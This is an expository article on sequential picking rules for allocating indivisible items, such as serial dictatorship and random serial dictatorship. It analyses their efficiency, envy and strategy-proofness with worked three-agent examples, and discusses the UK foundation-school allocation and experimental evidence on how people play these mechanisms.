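# Orders of agents built from ordinal rankings: efficiency, envy and manipulation in sequential picking rules

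## Rankings, orders of agents and the tests applied to them

A sequential picking rule allocates indivisible items without money by having participants take turns, in a given order, choosing from what remains. Colleges assign dormitory rooms this way, and *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) lists other uses, such as assigning school seats, civil servants' postings, legislative positions and cadets' army branches. Economists study these rules under matching or house allocation, and computer scientists under computational social choice. Both ask whether the result wastes opportunities, how much envy it leaves, and whether a participant can do better by lying about what she wants, and the answers depend a lot on where the order comes from.

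### The model

A finite set of objects is to be shared out among a finite set of agents, who choose them. Each agent has a ranking, a list of the objects from best to worst, without ties unless the text mentions them. Rankings are ordinal, meaning they record that an agent likes one object better than another, but not by how much. An allocation gives each agent exactly one object and never gives two agents the same one. Rules that let agents collect several objects need a few more definitions. An order is a single list of the agents that fixes who picks first, second and so on.

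Three agents and three objects are enough to show most of the difficulties:

- Ann ranks a, b, c.
- Ben ranks a, c, b.
- Cal ranks b, a, c.

Ann, Ben and Cal each rank three items, a, b and c, from best to worst. Ann's ranking is a, b, c; Ben's is a, c, b; and Cal's is b, a, c.

### Making an order and using it

Every rule of this kind combines an order rule, which produces an order of the agents, with a separate procedure that uses the order to produce an allocation. Either can be changed without changing the other.

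The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) uses an order of applicants to assign medical graduates to regional "foundation schools" for their first training posts. Before the 2024 round, the order was based on merit. Clinical Services Journal's *Engagement launched over changes to foundation trainee programme allocation* describes a ranking by educational performance and a situational judgement test, with the highest-ranking applicants getting their preferred school first. Since then, a computer has generated the order, and performance at medical school plays no part in it.

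UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* also describes how the office uses the order. An algorithm works down the list twice. On the first pass, it gives each applicant her first-choice school if that school still has places, and otherwise skips her. On the second pass, it gives each unplaced applicant the school she ranks highest among those with places left. The same order applies again when applicants move on to groups and individual programmes. In the 2026 round, according to UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*, 10,810 applicants got a school and 82.3% of them got their first preference. The office is keeping the method for 2027.

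When the order is Ben, Ann, Cal and each agent takes her favourite remaining object in a single pass (serial dictatorship), Ben gets a, Ann gets b and Cal gets c. In two passes, Ben gets a, the algorithm skips Ann because her first choice is gone, and Cal gets b. Ann then gets c, the only object left, on the second pass. Ann and Cal therefore swap objects between the two procedures, even though the rankings and the order are the same.

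The order of agents can be set in five ways. Someone can fix it in advance, for instance by seniority or waiting time. It can be drawn by lottery, and *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) reports that colleges almost always use a lottery when allocating dormitory rooms. A formula can compute it from the agents' reported rankings. Earlier picks or nominations can determine it during the process, as in what *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2026) calls sequential dictatorships, where the next agent to choose may depend on what earlier agents received. A planner can also merge the objects' priorities into one order.

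A priority is an object's ranking of the agents. The usual example is a school's list of who has the stronger claim to a seat, with siblings of current pupils and children from the neighbourhood near the top. Priorities differ from a picking order because each object has its own, and they often disagree. This is why, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez observe, a single lottery cannot settle school places the way it settles dormitory rooms. Agents choose what rankings to report, but the law dictates a school's priorities, so no family can misreport them. Hamdan takes this as the reason a planner can safely build an order from priorities.

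### Pareto efficiency

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes some agent better off without making any agent worse off. The allocation that gives b to Ann, c to Ben and a to Cal is not Pareto efficient, because Ann prefers a to b and Cal prefers b to a. If they swapped, both would be better off and Ben would still have c.

Looking for swaps between two agents is not always enough, because Feng and Coreno point out that an improvement may need a cycle of three or more. For example, three people might each hold their second choice, with the first person's favourite held by the second, the second's by the third, and the third's by the first. If any two of them swapped, one would end up with her third choice, but if each gives her object to the person whose favourite it is, all three get their first choices.

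Efficiency depends only on the agents' rankings. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, explain that schools count here as resources for students to consume, so a school's priorities do not affect whether an allocation is efficient. The test is also weak in that it does not depend on which agents do well. For example, giving Ben a, Cal b and Ann c is efficient, even though Ann gets the object she likes least.

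### Envy, and why some of it has to stay

An agent envies another if she prefers what the other received to what she received. When Ann has a, Ben has c and Cal has b, Ben envies Ann. In 1967, the economist Duncan Foley introduced the requirement that allocations be free of envy. Below is the number of cases of envy in each of the example's six possible allocations, counting each pair of an agent and someone she envies as one case.

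| Allocation | Who envies whom | Cases of envy | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann a, Ben b, Cal c | Ben envies Ann and Cal; Cal envies Ann and Ben | 4 | No: Ben and Cal would swap |
| Ann a, Ben c, Cal b | Ben envies Ann | 1 | Yes |
| Ann b, Ben a, Cal c | Ann envies Ben; Cal envies Ann and Ben | 3 | Yes |
| Ann b, Ben c, Cal a | Ann envies Cal; Ben envies Cal; Cal envies Ann | 3 | No: Ann and Cal would swap |
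| Ann c, Ben a, Cal b | Ann envies Ben and Cal | 2 | Yes |
| Ann c, Ben b, Cal a | Ann envies Ben and Cal; Ben envies Ann and Cal; Cal envies Ben | 5 | No: Ann and Ben would swap |

We can check by hand that the three allocations are efficient. If Ann gets a and Cal gets b, both have their favourites, and Ben could improve only by taking a from Ann. If Ben gets a and Ann gets b, Ben has his favourite and will not trade it, so Ann cannot improve. She will therefore keep b, which means Cal cannot improve either. If Ben gets a and Cal gets b, both have their favourites, and Ann can gain only at the expense of one of them.

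No row has a zero, because Ann and Ben both rank a first, and whichever of them doesn't get it envies whoever does. If Cal gets a, they both envy Cal. Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris (2019), in *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems*, state more generally that with as many objects as agents, an envy-free allocation exists only if all the agents have different favourites. Every object is assigned to someone, so an agent without her favourite envies whoever has it. If every ranking is equally likely, all the favourites differ 2 times in 9 with three agents and three objects, and less than once in 2,700 with ten of each.

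Spare objects can eliminate envy, but the resulting allocation may be inefficient. Suppose Cal leaves and all three objects remain for Ann and Ben, whose rankings are the ones Gan and colleagues use to make this point. The only envy-free allocation gives Ann *b* and Ben *c* and leaves *a* unassigned. This allocation is not Pareto efficient, because giving *a* to Ann would make her better off without making Ben worse off.

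The conflict is sharpest between two agents with identical rankings. They must receive different objects and they agree on which is better, so one envies the other. Feng and Coreno conclude that every deterministic rule contains, explicitly or implicitly, a way of breaking ties between such agents. A lottery can give both agents the same chances beforehand, but they still end up with different objects.

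So comparing rules means comparing how much envy each one leaves, which can be measured in several ways. Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024), in *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation*, measure an agent's envy by the number of agents she envies. They then consider the number of envious agents, the largest amount of envy any one agent feels, and the total. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, use the same three measures for ordinal rankings. These measures can rank allocations differently. The allocations (Ann a, Ben c, Cal b) and (Ann c, Ben a, Cal b) tie on the number of envious agents, with one each. The first is better on total envy, which is the measure shown in the table, because Ben envies one agent in the first and Ann envies two in the second.

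All of these measures count agents. They cannot show that Ben might be heartbroken to lose object *a* while Ann would hardly notice, because rankings do not contain that information. Envy-freeness up to one object (EF1), a relaxation popular elsewhere in fair division, is also of little use here. It permits envy that disappears once some object is removed from the envied bundle, and when everyone holds a single object, removing it leaves nothing to envy. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy (2024), in *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation*, set such relaxations aside for this reason and count envy instead.

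### Justified envy

Where objects have priorities, an agent has justified envy if she prefers another agent's object and has higher priority for it than the agent who holds it. Suppose a is a seat at a school that gives priority to students who live closer, and Ben lives next door while Ann lives across town. If Ann gets a, Ben's envy is justified. If the school were on Ann's street instead, he would still envy her, but his envy would not be justified. This matters in practice because priorities usually rest on law, and Che and colleagues note that violating them can lead to legal challenges from parents.

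Hamdan distinguishes cases of justified envy from pairs. A case consists of the envious agent, the agent she envies and the object, while a pair omits the envied agent. A student who has justified envy of two pupils at the same school therefore counts as two cases but one pair. The two counts are equal when every object is a single seat.

Sometimes a planner can reduce the number of justified cases of envy but not the total number. If Ann, Ben and Cal all ranked the items in the order a, b, c, each of the six possible allocations would contain exactly three cases of envy, one for each pair of agents. How many of them were justified would depend on who got what.

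Getting rid of justified envy altogether can be incompatible with efficiency. Che and colleagues show this with three students, and their priorities carry over to the running example. Let the priority list for a run Cal, Ben, Ann, and the list for b run Ann, Cal, Ben. Then each of the three efficient allocations has a justified complaint in it:

- In (Ann a, Ben c, Cal b), Ben has a better claim to a than Ann.
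- In (Ann b, Ben a, Cal c), Cal has a better claim to a than Ben.
- In (Ann c, Ben a, Cal b), Ann has a better claim to b than Cal.

The only allocation with no justified envy is (Ann b, Ben c, Cal a), but Ann and Cal would both prefer to swap. So under these priorities, no allocation is both efficient and free of justified envy.

### Strategy-proofness and non-bossiness

All of this assumes that the agents report their rankings honestly. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. The two-pass procedure is not strategy-proof. With the order Ben, Ann, Cal, Ann ends up with c if she is honest. If she pretends that b is her favourite, the first pass gives Ben a and Ann b, and Cal has to wait for c.

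UKFPO's applicants never see their place in the order, which the computer generates only after they have submitted their choices of school. Somebody in Ann's position therefore couldn't be sure of gaining from the lie, and if she were first in the order, it would lose her *a*. This makes the gamble harder to judge, but it doesn't make honesty safe, which strategy-proofness requires. Boston's old school assignment system also filled first choices before second ones, and Che and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which about 80% of subjects misreported their preferences under it. Once people misreport, the other tests become less reliable too, because an allocation that is efficient for the reported rankings may be a poor one for the real ones.

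A rule is non-bossy if no agent can change what others receive without changing what she herself receives. The following rule, adapted from an example of Feng and Coreno, violates this condition. Ben always picks first. If he ranks c second, Ann picks next; if he ranks b second, Cal does. Ben's honest ranking is a, c, b, which gives him a, Ann b and Cal c. If he reports a, b, c instead, he still gets a, but Cal gets b and Ann gets c. Ben never gains by lying, but Cal gains from this lie and so has a reason to offer Ben something for it.

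That possibility of collusion is the most common argument for the condition. Szilvia Pápai proved in 2000 that, when rankings are strict, a rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy exactly when it is group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) shows that this equivalence fails in both directions when agents may be indifferent between objects.

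Another defence of non-bossiness allows for agents who also care what others receive, as Ben might if he dislikes Ann. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) considers agents who put their own outcome first and other people's second. It finds that a mechanism that is safe from manipulation by purely self-interested agents remains safe with these agents exactly when it is non-bossy.

William Thomson doubts that non-bossiness deserves its standing. In *Non-bossiness* (2014), he traces the condition to Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, who introduced it in 1981, and argues that the definition captures less than the name suggests. In Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's own example of a bossy rule, one agent's preferences decide which of two others receives everything, but the "boss" gets nothing. Dictatorial rules, however, satisfy non-bossiness. Thomson thinks the condition alone is too weak to deal with collusion,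 and that its main merit is technical, because it helps mathematicians sort rules into manageable classes.

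## Serial dictatorship with a fixed order

In a serial dictatorship, each agent picks once, in an order that is fixed beforehand and does not depend on what the agents report. In *A General Equivalence Theorem for Allocation of Indivisible Objects*, Carroll (2013) describes the procedure step by step. The first agent takes her favourite object and both drop out, then the second agent takes her favourite of what remains, and so on until nobody is left. With Ann (a, b, c), Ben (a, c, b) and Cal (b, a, c), the six possible orders give the following allocations.

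| Order | Ann gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Cases of envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | a | c | b | 1 |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | a | c | b | 1 |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | a | c | b | 1 |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | c | a | b | 2 |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | c | a | b | 2 |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | b | a | c | 3 |

The six orders in the example lead to only three allocations, which are exactly the efficient ones. In general, an allocation is efficient if and only if some order leads to it.

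### Efficiency, in both directions

For any order, serial dictatorship produces an allocation in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. If another allocation makes nobody worse off, the first agent must get the same object in it, because she already has her favourite and her ranking has no ties. The second agent must then keep her object too, because it is her favourite of those left. The same argument applies to each later agent in turn, so the two allocations are identical.

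The converse starts from an efficient allocation and finds an order that produces it. At least one agent must hold her favourite object. Suppose nobody did. No agent's favourite could be unassigned, because she could then exchange her own object for it. So every agent could point to whoever holds her favourite, and following the pointers would eventually lead back to an agent already visited. The agents on that loop could pass their objects around it so that each got her favourite, which contradicts efficiency.

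So some agent holds her favourite object. She goes first in the order, and we set her aside with her object. The allocation among the remaining agents is still efficient, since any improvement to it would also have improved the original allocation. One of them therefore holds her favourite of the remaining objects, and she goes second. Repeating this step gives every agent a place in the order. *Possible and Necessary Allocations via Sequential Mechanisms* (Aziz, Walsh and Xia, 2014) credits the result to a 1998 paper by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez. Brams and King generalized the result in 2005 to sequences where an agent may have several turns.

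An order leads to a given efficient allocation exactly when no agent envies anyone who picks after her. In (Ann a, Ben c, Cal b), Ben envies Ann and there is no other envy, so the three orders with Ann ahead of Ben all work. In (Ann c, Ben a, Cal b), Ann envies both of the others and must pick last, which leaves two orders. In (Ann b, Ben a, Cal c), Cal envies both of the others and Ann envies Ben, so only the order Ben, Ann, Cal works.

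Whoever fixes the order can therefore bring about any efficient allocation, provided she knows the rankings. One of these allocations has the least possible total envy, at least when there are as many objects as agents. In that case, an agent envies one person for each object she ranks above her own, so every Pareto improvement reduces total envy, and an allocation with the least envy must be efficient.

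Aziz and colleagues cite a 2013 result of Saban and Sethuraman that deciding whether any order would give a chosen agent a chosen object is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. A planner who has a complete allocation in mind can quickly check whether it is efficient and, if it is, read off an order that produces it. It is harder to find an efficient allocation when she has specified only one assignment.

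### Why honesty is safe

The objects left when an agent's turn comes depend on the agents before her, not on her own report. Her true ranking gets her the best of these objects, and a false ranking can't get her a better one, so serial dictatorship is strategy-proof. The two-pass procedure is not strategy-proof, because an agent's report can affect when her turn comes.

An agent's report affects later agents only through the object she takes. If two different reports get her the same object, everyone after her faces the same choices, so the rule is non-bossy.

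Pápai's theorem then implies that no group can manipulate the rule, which can also be proved directly. Suppose a group misreports, and take the first agent in the order whose object changes as a result. Everyone before her still takes the same object, so she chooses from the same set. An honest report would have given her the same object again, so she must have misreported, and she has given up her favourite available object for a worse one.

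### Picking live and submitting rankings

A planner can run a serial dictatorship live, calling the agents one at a time to choose from what is left, or she can collect everyone's ranking and have a computer pick for them. Honest agents get the same objects either way, and no agent can gain by lying in either version. But Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argues that when people pick live, they can recognize much more easily that lying doesn't help.

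Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, compared with any alternative from the point where the two first differ, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best possible outcome. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose the order is Ben, Ann, Cal, and Ann prefers a to b and b to c. If they pick live and Ben takes a, Ann can take b for certain, and the only alternative is c. If she has to submit a ranking instead, she doesn't know what Ben will take. The honest ranking a, b, c gets her b if Ben takes a, while the false ranking b, a, c gets her a if Ben takes b. Her best outcome from lying is better than her worst outcome from honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant.

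Ranking honestly is still dominant, but Ann has to check each of Ben's options to see that. Both rankings get her b if he takes a, and a if he takes b. If he takes c, the honest ranking gets her a and the false one only b. She doesn't need to check these cases with live picking because, as Pycia and Troyan explain in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, each agent moves only once and chooses from a set that is already fixed.

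Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone incapable of this case-by-case reasoning could still recognize it as dominant. Li also proves that a planner can run an allocation rule in an obviously strategy-proof way exactly when she can run it by making each participant only promises that the participant can check. Ann can see what is on the table but not what a computer did with her ranking.

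Li tested the theory at Ohio State University in August 2015 with 144 students. They first played twenty rounds of auctions and then, in new groups of four, ten rounds of serial dictatorship for four money prizes worth between nothing and $1.25. Everybody saw what the prizes were worth and so knew what the others wanted. Each player learned her own score, a random number from 1 to 10, and players with higher scores picked first. In half of the 36 groups, players picked in turn, while in the other half they had 90 seconds to submit a ranking of the prizes. The instructions gave no advice on how to play.

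In February 2017, Li ran the game again with 404 new subjects, who played only once, for prizes of up to $15. The table shows the share of games whose allocation differed from the one honest play would have produced.

| | Submitted rankings | Live picking |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| 2015, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| 2015, all ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| 2017, one round, higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

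Players had to rank four sums of money by size, and 29% of the rankings they submitted in 2015 were wrong. The most common mistake was swapping the two best prizes. Results with submitted rankings improved over the ten rounds, but not significantly in statistical terms. The stakes were higher in 2017, but a third of the rankings were still wrong, and these errors cost the players who made them $2.30 on average.

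The gap is large, but it may not be due to obvious strategy-proofness alone. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that an agent who takes a when she could have had b is in effect comparing two rankings that differ only in which of the two comes first. That comparison is easy because the rankings lead to different results only when one gets her a and the other gets her b. Someone filling in a whole ranking may never make this comparison, and the swap so common in Li's data looks like a result of not making it. Live picking makes the comparison hard to miss and is also obviously strategy-proof, so Li's experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

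An experiment by Bó and Hakimov, in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), comes closer to doing so. In their procedure, each agent provisionally picks one object from a menu. If she can't have it, she gets a shorter menu and picks again. The procedure presents one choice at a time, as live picking does, but it is not obviously strategy-proof because a pick can fail. Zhang reports that for serial dictatorship, the rate of honest play was 72% with submitted rankings, 75% with provisional picks and 98% with live picking.

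The difference between 72% and 75% is not significant, which favours Li's explanation. But participants got significantly better objects with provisional picks than with submitted rankings, and live picking did not improve on that. The mistakes people still made with provisional picks seem to have been mostly harmless. So the evidence supports live picking if the aim is honest reports, but the provisional version may do nearly as well if the aim is only that people get the right objects.

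Obvious strategy-proofness doesn't always help. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied rationing problems and found that an obviously strategy-proof mechanism performed no better than one in which people reported what they wanted. Non-binding feedback while people were still deciding what to report helped a great deal. According to Zhang, Brown, Stephenson and Velez attribute the obviously strategy-proof mechanism's result to mistakes that accumulated over the several moves each person had to make. Agents in a live serial dictatorship move only once, so this problem should not arise.

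Live picking also has drawbacks. Li concedes that obvious strategy-proofness does not account for how hard it is to work out which option is best. By this definition even a multiple-choice maths quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, and an agent looking at several hundred posts may struggle to find her favourite. Live picking is also slow. At one minute each, the 10,810 medical graduates who got a school in the UK's 2026 round would take more than a week to pick, even going nonstop.

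### How much envy a fixed order leaves

An agent can envy only those who picked before her, because anything a later agent received was still available at her turn and she chose something she preferred. With n agents, there are therefore at most n(n − 1)/2 cases of envy, one for each pair of agents. The number reaches this maximum when all the rankings are identical, because each agent then envies everyone who picked before her. With four agents, that is 6 cases, whatever the order.

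When tastes differ, there is usually less envy, and we can calculate how much. Suppose n agents rank n objects independently, with every ranking equally likely. The agent in position t takes her favorite of the n − t + 1 objects left by the t − 1 agents before her. She envies a given earlier agent if she prefers that agent's object to her own, which means she prefers it to all n − t + 1 objects she could choose from.

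She envies the earlier agent if that agent's object is her favourite in the set made up of that object and the n − t + 1 objects still left. The earlier agents' rankings alone determine which objects are in this set, so each of the n − t + 2 objects is equally likely to be her favourite. The chance that she envies the earlier agent is therefore 1/(n − t + 2).

There are t − 1 earlier agents, so on average she envies (t − 1)/(n − t + 2) of them. For four agents, this gives:

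| Position | Objects left at her turn | Chance of envying a given earlier agent | Expected number she envies | Number she envies if all rankings are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | | | 2.42 | 6 |

With n agents, the expected number of pairs with envy is (n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n + 1)) − 2n − 1. This is about 12 of the 45 pairs with ten agents and 324 of the 4,950 pairs with a hundred. The share of pairs with envy therefore falls from 40% with four agents to 27% with ten and under 7% with a hundred.

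However, the envy is very unevenly spread. On average, the last agent, who takes whatever is left, envies half of the others, while the fiftieth of a hundred agents envies about one.

There is no envy if everyone has a different favourite, so independent tastes are not the best case. But people dividing up dormitory rooms or school places tend to agree somewhat about which are good, so I expect most real cases with four agents to fall between 2.4 and 6.

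### What sets serial dictatorship apart

Agents envy only those who pick before them, and this property nearly defines the rule. In 1994, Lars-Gunnar Svensson studied a condition called weak fairness, which requires a fixed order in which no agent ever envies anyone below her. (If every object had this order as its priority list, weak fairness would mean that there is no justified envy.) Serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies both weak fairness and non-wastefulness, which says that no agent prefers an unassigned object to her own. Feng and Coreno give a proof that makes no assumption about incentives. The agent at the top envies nobody and wants none of the unassigned objects, so she must have her favourite object. The next agent must then have her favourite of the rest, and so on down the order.

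Weak fairness can leave fewer agents with their first choice and create more envy. Suppose Ben changes his ranking to a, b, c, the same as Ann's. The order Ann, Ben, Cal then gives a to Ann, b to Ben and c to Cal. If Ben and Cal swapped b and c, two agents would have their first choice instead of one, and there would be two cases of envy instead of three. Weak fairness rules out this swap because Ben would envy Cal, who is below him in the order.

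In 1999, Svensson found another characterization, which doesn't involve envy. Serial dictatorships are the only rules that are strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral. Neutrality means that relabelling the objects in everyone's ranking changes the allocation only by the same relabelling. This rules out special treatment of a particular object, such as letting Ann keep a because she already lives there. Non-bossiness can't be dropped, since Svensson also constructed a bossy rule that is strategy-proof, neutral and efficient but not a serial dictatorship.

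The October 2026 version of Feng and Coreno's paper replaces non-bossiness with "fair treatment of equals", which should appeal to anyone who shares Thomson's doubts about non-bossiness. For any two agents, the new condition requires that the same one always get the better of their two objects when they report the same ranking, whatever that ranking is and whatever the others report. Feng and Coreno prove that a rule is non-wasteful, strategy-proof and fair to equals in this sense if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. Efficiency and non-bossiness therefore follow from these three conditions.

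To see why, suppose first that all agents report the same ranking. Who gets the best object, who gets the second best and so on gives an order of the agents. By fair treatment of equals, whenever two agents report the same ranking, the one higher in this order gets the better object. Let Ann be at the top. By non-wastefulness, somebody gets her favourite, a. Suppose Ben gets it and then switches to Ann's ranking. He must still get a, because otherwise an agent with that ranking could gain by reporting Ben's old one, which strategy-proofness rules out. But now Ann and Ben report the same ranking and Ben has the better object, which contradicts the order. So Ann gets a, and the same reasoning applies to the next agent and the remaining objects.

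The theorem is surprising because fair treatment of equals seems to require so little. It applies only when two agents report the same ranking. With ten agents, ten objects and all rankings equally likely, that happens about once in 80,000 cases. The condition would even allow the swap between Ben and Cal that weak fairness forbids, since Ann would still do better than Ben. Strategy-proofness extends the condition from these rare cases to all the others.

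Each of the three conditions excludes something that a planner might otherwise want to do:

- Without non-wastefulness, she could hold some objects back and run a serial dictatorship on the rest, even if agents prefer the objects she withheld.
- Without strategy-proofness, she could hand out as many first choices as possible, then as many second choices, and use a fixed order to settle draws. But agents could exploit this. If Ann and Cal both rank a, b, c and Ben ranks b, c, a, such a rule gives Ann a, Ben b and Cal c. If Cal pretends that b is the favourite, the rule can give Cal b and Ben c, so that two agents get their reported first choice and one a second choice. Cal has moved up from c to b.
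- Without fair treatment of equals, she could let agents own objects and trade them. If Ann owns a and Ben owns b, Ann does better when both of them rank a first and b second, and Ben does better when both rank b first and a second.

Trading from ownership is efficient, and no group can manipulate it. Its only fault here is that it favours Ann over Ben in some cases and Ben over Ann in others. Feng and Coreno present such reversals as unavoidable for every non-wasteful and strategy-proof rule that is not a serial dictatorship. Any such rule must treat one agent better than another in one case where the two report alike, and do the opposite in another such case. How serious this is depends on the reason for the reversal. If Ann already lives in room a, most people would think she has a good claim to it. The fairness of a fixed order also depends on where the order comes from. Feng and Coreno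 acknowledge that unless the order is based on seniority, waiting time or something similar, fair treatment of equals is merely a demand for consistency.

Their other characterization starts from the identical-preference lower bound, which requires that every agent do at least as well as she would if everyone shared her ranking. Serial dictatorship satisfies this bound. Only t − 1 objects are gone when the agent in position t picks, so she always gets one of her top t objects, and if all the rankings are the same, she gets exactly her t-th choice.

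Under the bound, the order cannot depend on earlier picks, as it does in sequential dictatorships. Suppose Ann always picks first. If she takes a, Ben picks second and Cal third; otherwise Cal picks second and Ben third. If all three rank the objects a, b, c, Ann takes a and Ben gets b. If Ann's favourite then changes to b, she takes b, Cal takes a and Ben is left with c. Ben is worse off because Ann stopped competing for his favourite object.

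Together with non-wastefulness, strategy-proofness and a weaker form of fair treatment of equals, the lower bound again singles out serial dictatorship. The weaker form lets other agents' reports determine which of two agents with the same ranking does better, but the ranking the two share must not affect this. Any other rule that satisfies the lower bound, non-wastefulness and strategy-proofness must therefore reverse which agent does better in some such pair when their shared ranking changes, even if no other agent changes her report.

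All these results assume that every agent must receive an object. If agents may go without one, the theorem on fair treatment of equals still holds, as long as nobody has to accept an object she would rather not have. However, the lower bound no longer implies that the order must be fixed.

### When agents are indifferent

Ties between objects break the efficiency proof, which relied on the first agent having only one favourite. *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) shows this with two football tickets, one for a game against Liverpool and one for a game against City. Ann picks first and doesn't mind which game she sees, while Ben wants to see Liverpool. If Ann tosses a coin and takes the Liverpool ticket, Ben gets City. This is inefficient because swapping tickets would help Ben and leave Ann no worse off.

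The solution is to guarantee Ann one of her favourites at her turn without yet settling which one. Ben then gets the best object that still leaves a favourite for Ann. Ann likes City as much as Liverpool, so Ben gets Liverpool. In a longer order, each agent gets the best object she can have while everyone before her still gets something as good as they were guaranteed. Checking whether an agent can have an object under this condition is a matching problem that a computer can solve quickly. Svensson studied rules of this type in 1994. Chernulich and Yenmez extend them to sequences with several turns per agent and call the result the forward-looking draft.

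*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) describes serial dictatorship with ties as a process of elimination. From all possible allocations, the first agent keeps the ones she likes best, the second agent keeps her favourites among those, and so on. Every allocation that survives to the end is efficient. If another allocation improved on a survivor, at least one agent would strictly prefer it. Everyone before the first such agent in the order would be indifferent between the two, so both would still be available at her turn, and she would have eliminated the survivor.

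If several allocations remain after the last agent's turn, every agent is indifferent between them, so the planner can choose any of them. An agent still can't gain by misreporting her preferences on her own, because her report doesn't affect which allocations are left when her turn comes.

This restores only efficiency, though. The three-agent example with the order Ann, Ben, Cal shows this if Ann now likes a and b equally, with c last. If she takes a, Ben gets c and Cal gets b. If she takes b, Ben gets a and Cal gets c. Both allocations are efficient. The forward-looking rule chooses the second because Ben prefers it and he picks before Cal, even though it leaves two cases of envy and the first leaves only one.

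Ann could change this by claiming to prefer a to b. She would then get a, which she likes just as much as b, and Cal would get b instead of c. Cal therefore has a reason to offer her something for the lie, so serial dictatorship is no longer safe from manipulation by groups once there are ties.

The forward-looking rule also needs everyone's ranking before the first pick, as Chernulich and Yenmez note, so agents can't just choose when their turn comes. In a live draft, Ann could still ask Ben which game he wants to see, but she doesn't have to.

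## Drawing the order by lottery

When nobody has a better claim than anyone else to pick first, the planner can draw the order at random. Random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, makes every order of the agents equally likely and then runs a serial dictatorship in the order drawn. In the running example of Ann (a, b, c), Ben (a, c, b) and Cal (b, a, c), three of the six orders give Ann a, Ben c and Cal b, two give Ann c, Ben a and Cal b, and one gives Ann b, Ben a and Cal c. The chances are therefore:

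| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cal | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Drawing the order at random gives each agent a lottery over what they receive. Every allocation the draw can produce is efficient, because every fixed order leads to an efficient allocation. The rule is also strategy-proof, because an agent gains nothing by misreporting their ranking under any order, and therefore gains nothing on average.

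### Fairness before the draw and envy after it

Random serial dictatorship ignores any priorities the objects may have. It satisfies equal treatment of equals, which means that two agents who report the same ranking have the same chances of getting each object. This fairness holds only before the draw. Afterwards, some agents pick before others, and the amount of envy depends on the order drawn. In the example, the six orders leave 1.67 cases of envy on average, while the best of them leaves one.

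The lottery spreads the risk of envy among the agents. With four agents and independent random tastes, each agent envies 0.6 others on average under a lottery, compared with 1.5 for the last agent in a fixed order.

An agent can also feel envy before the draw, by preferring someone else's lottery to her own. Ann has a 2/3 chance of getting a or b, while Cal has a 5/6 chance, so Ann envies Cal if she values moving from c to b more than three quarters as much as moving from c to a. She never prefers Ben's lottery, although after the draw she envies Ben half the time and Cal only a third of the time.

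Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, were the first to notice envy of this kind. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, found that Wikipedia's article on the rule wrongly ruled it out. Such envy is compatible with strategy-proofness, which implies only that Ann wouldn't gain by reporting Cal's ranking. Her report would also change Cal's chances, which are so good because nobody else ranks b first. If Ann reported b, a, c too, each of them would get b half the time, and Ann's chance of getting a or b would still be 2/3.

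### Efficient outcomes from an inefficient lottery

Economists can compare lotteries using rankings alone. One lottery dominates another for an agent if it gives her at least as high a chance of her favourite object, at least as high a chance of one of her top two, and so on down her ranking, with a higher chance at one or more of these steps. She then prefers the dominating lottery under any numerical values that fit her ranking. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a set of lotteries ordinally efficient if no other set improves some agents' lotteries in this sense and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

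They found an example with four agents in which random serial dictatorship fails this test. Manea (2009) gives a simpler version in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*. Eve and Fay rank a, b, c, d, while Gus and Hal rank b, a, c, d. In every order, the first two agents take a and b, the third takes c and the last gets d. Eve gets b only if Fay picks first and she picks second, which happens with probability 1/12. Similarly, Gus gets a only if Hal picks first and he picks second.

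| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve and Fay, each | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gus and Hal, each | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Eve would exchange her 1/12 chance of b for Gus's 1/12 chance of a, and he would agree. Fay and Hal could make the same exchange. All four would then be better off, with a 1/2 chance of their favourite, no chance of their second choice, and the same chances of c and d as before. The problem isn't visible in any single outcome of the draw, because whenever Eve gets b, Fay rather than Gus gets a, and Fay won't trade it.

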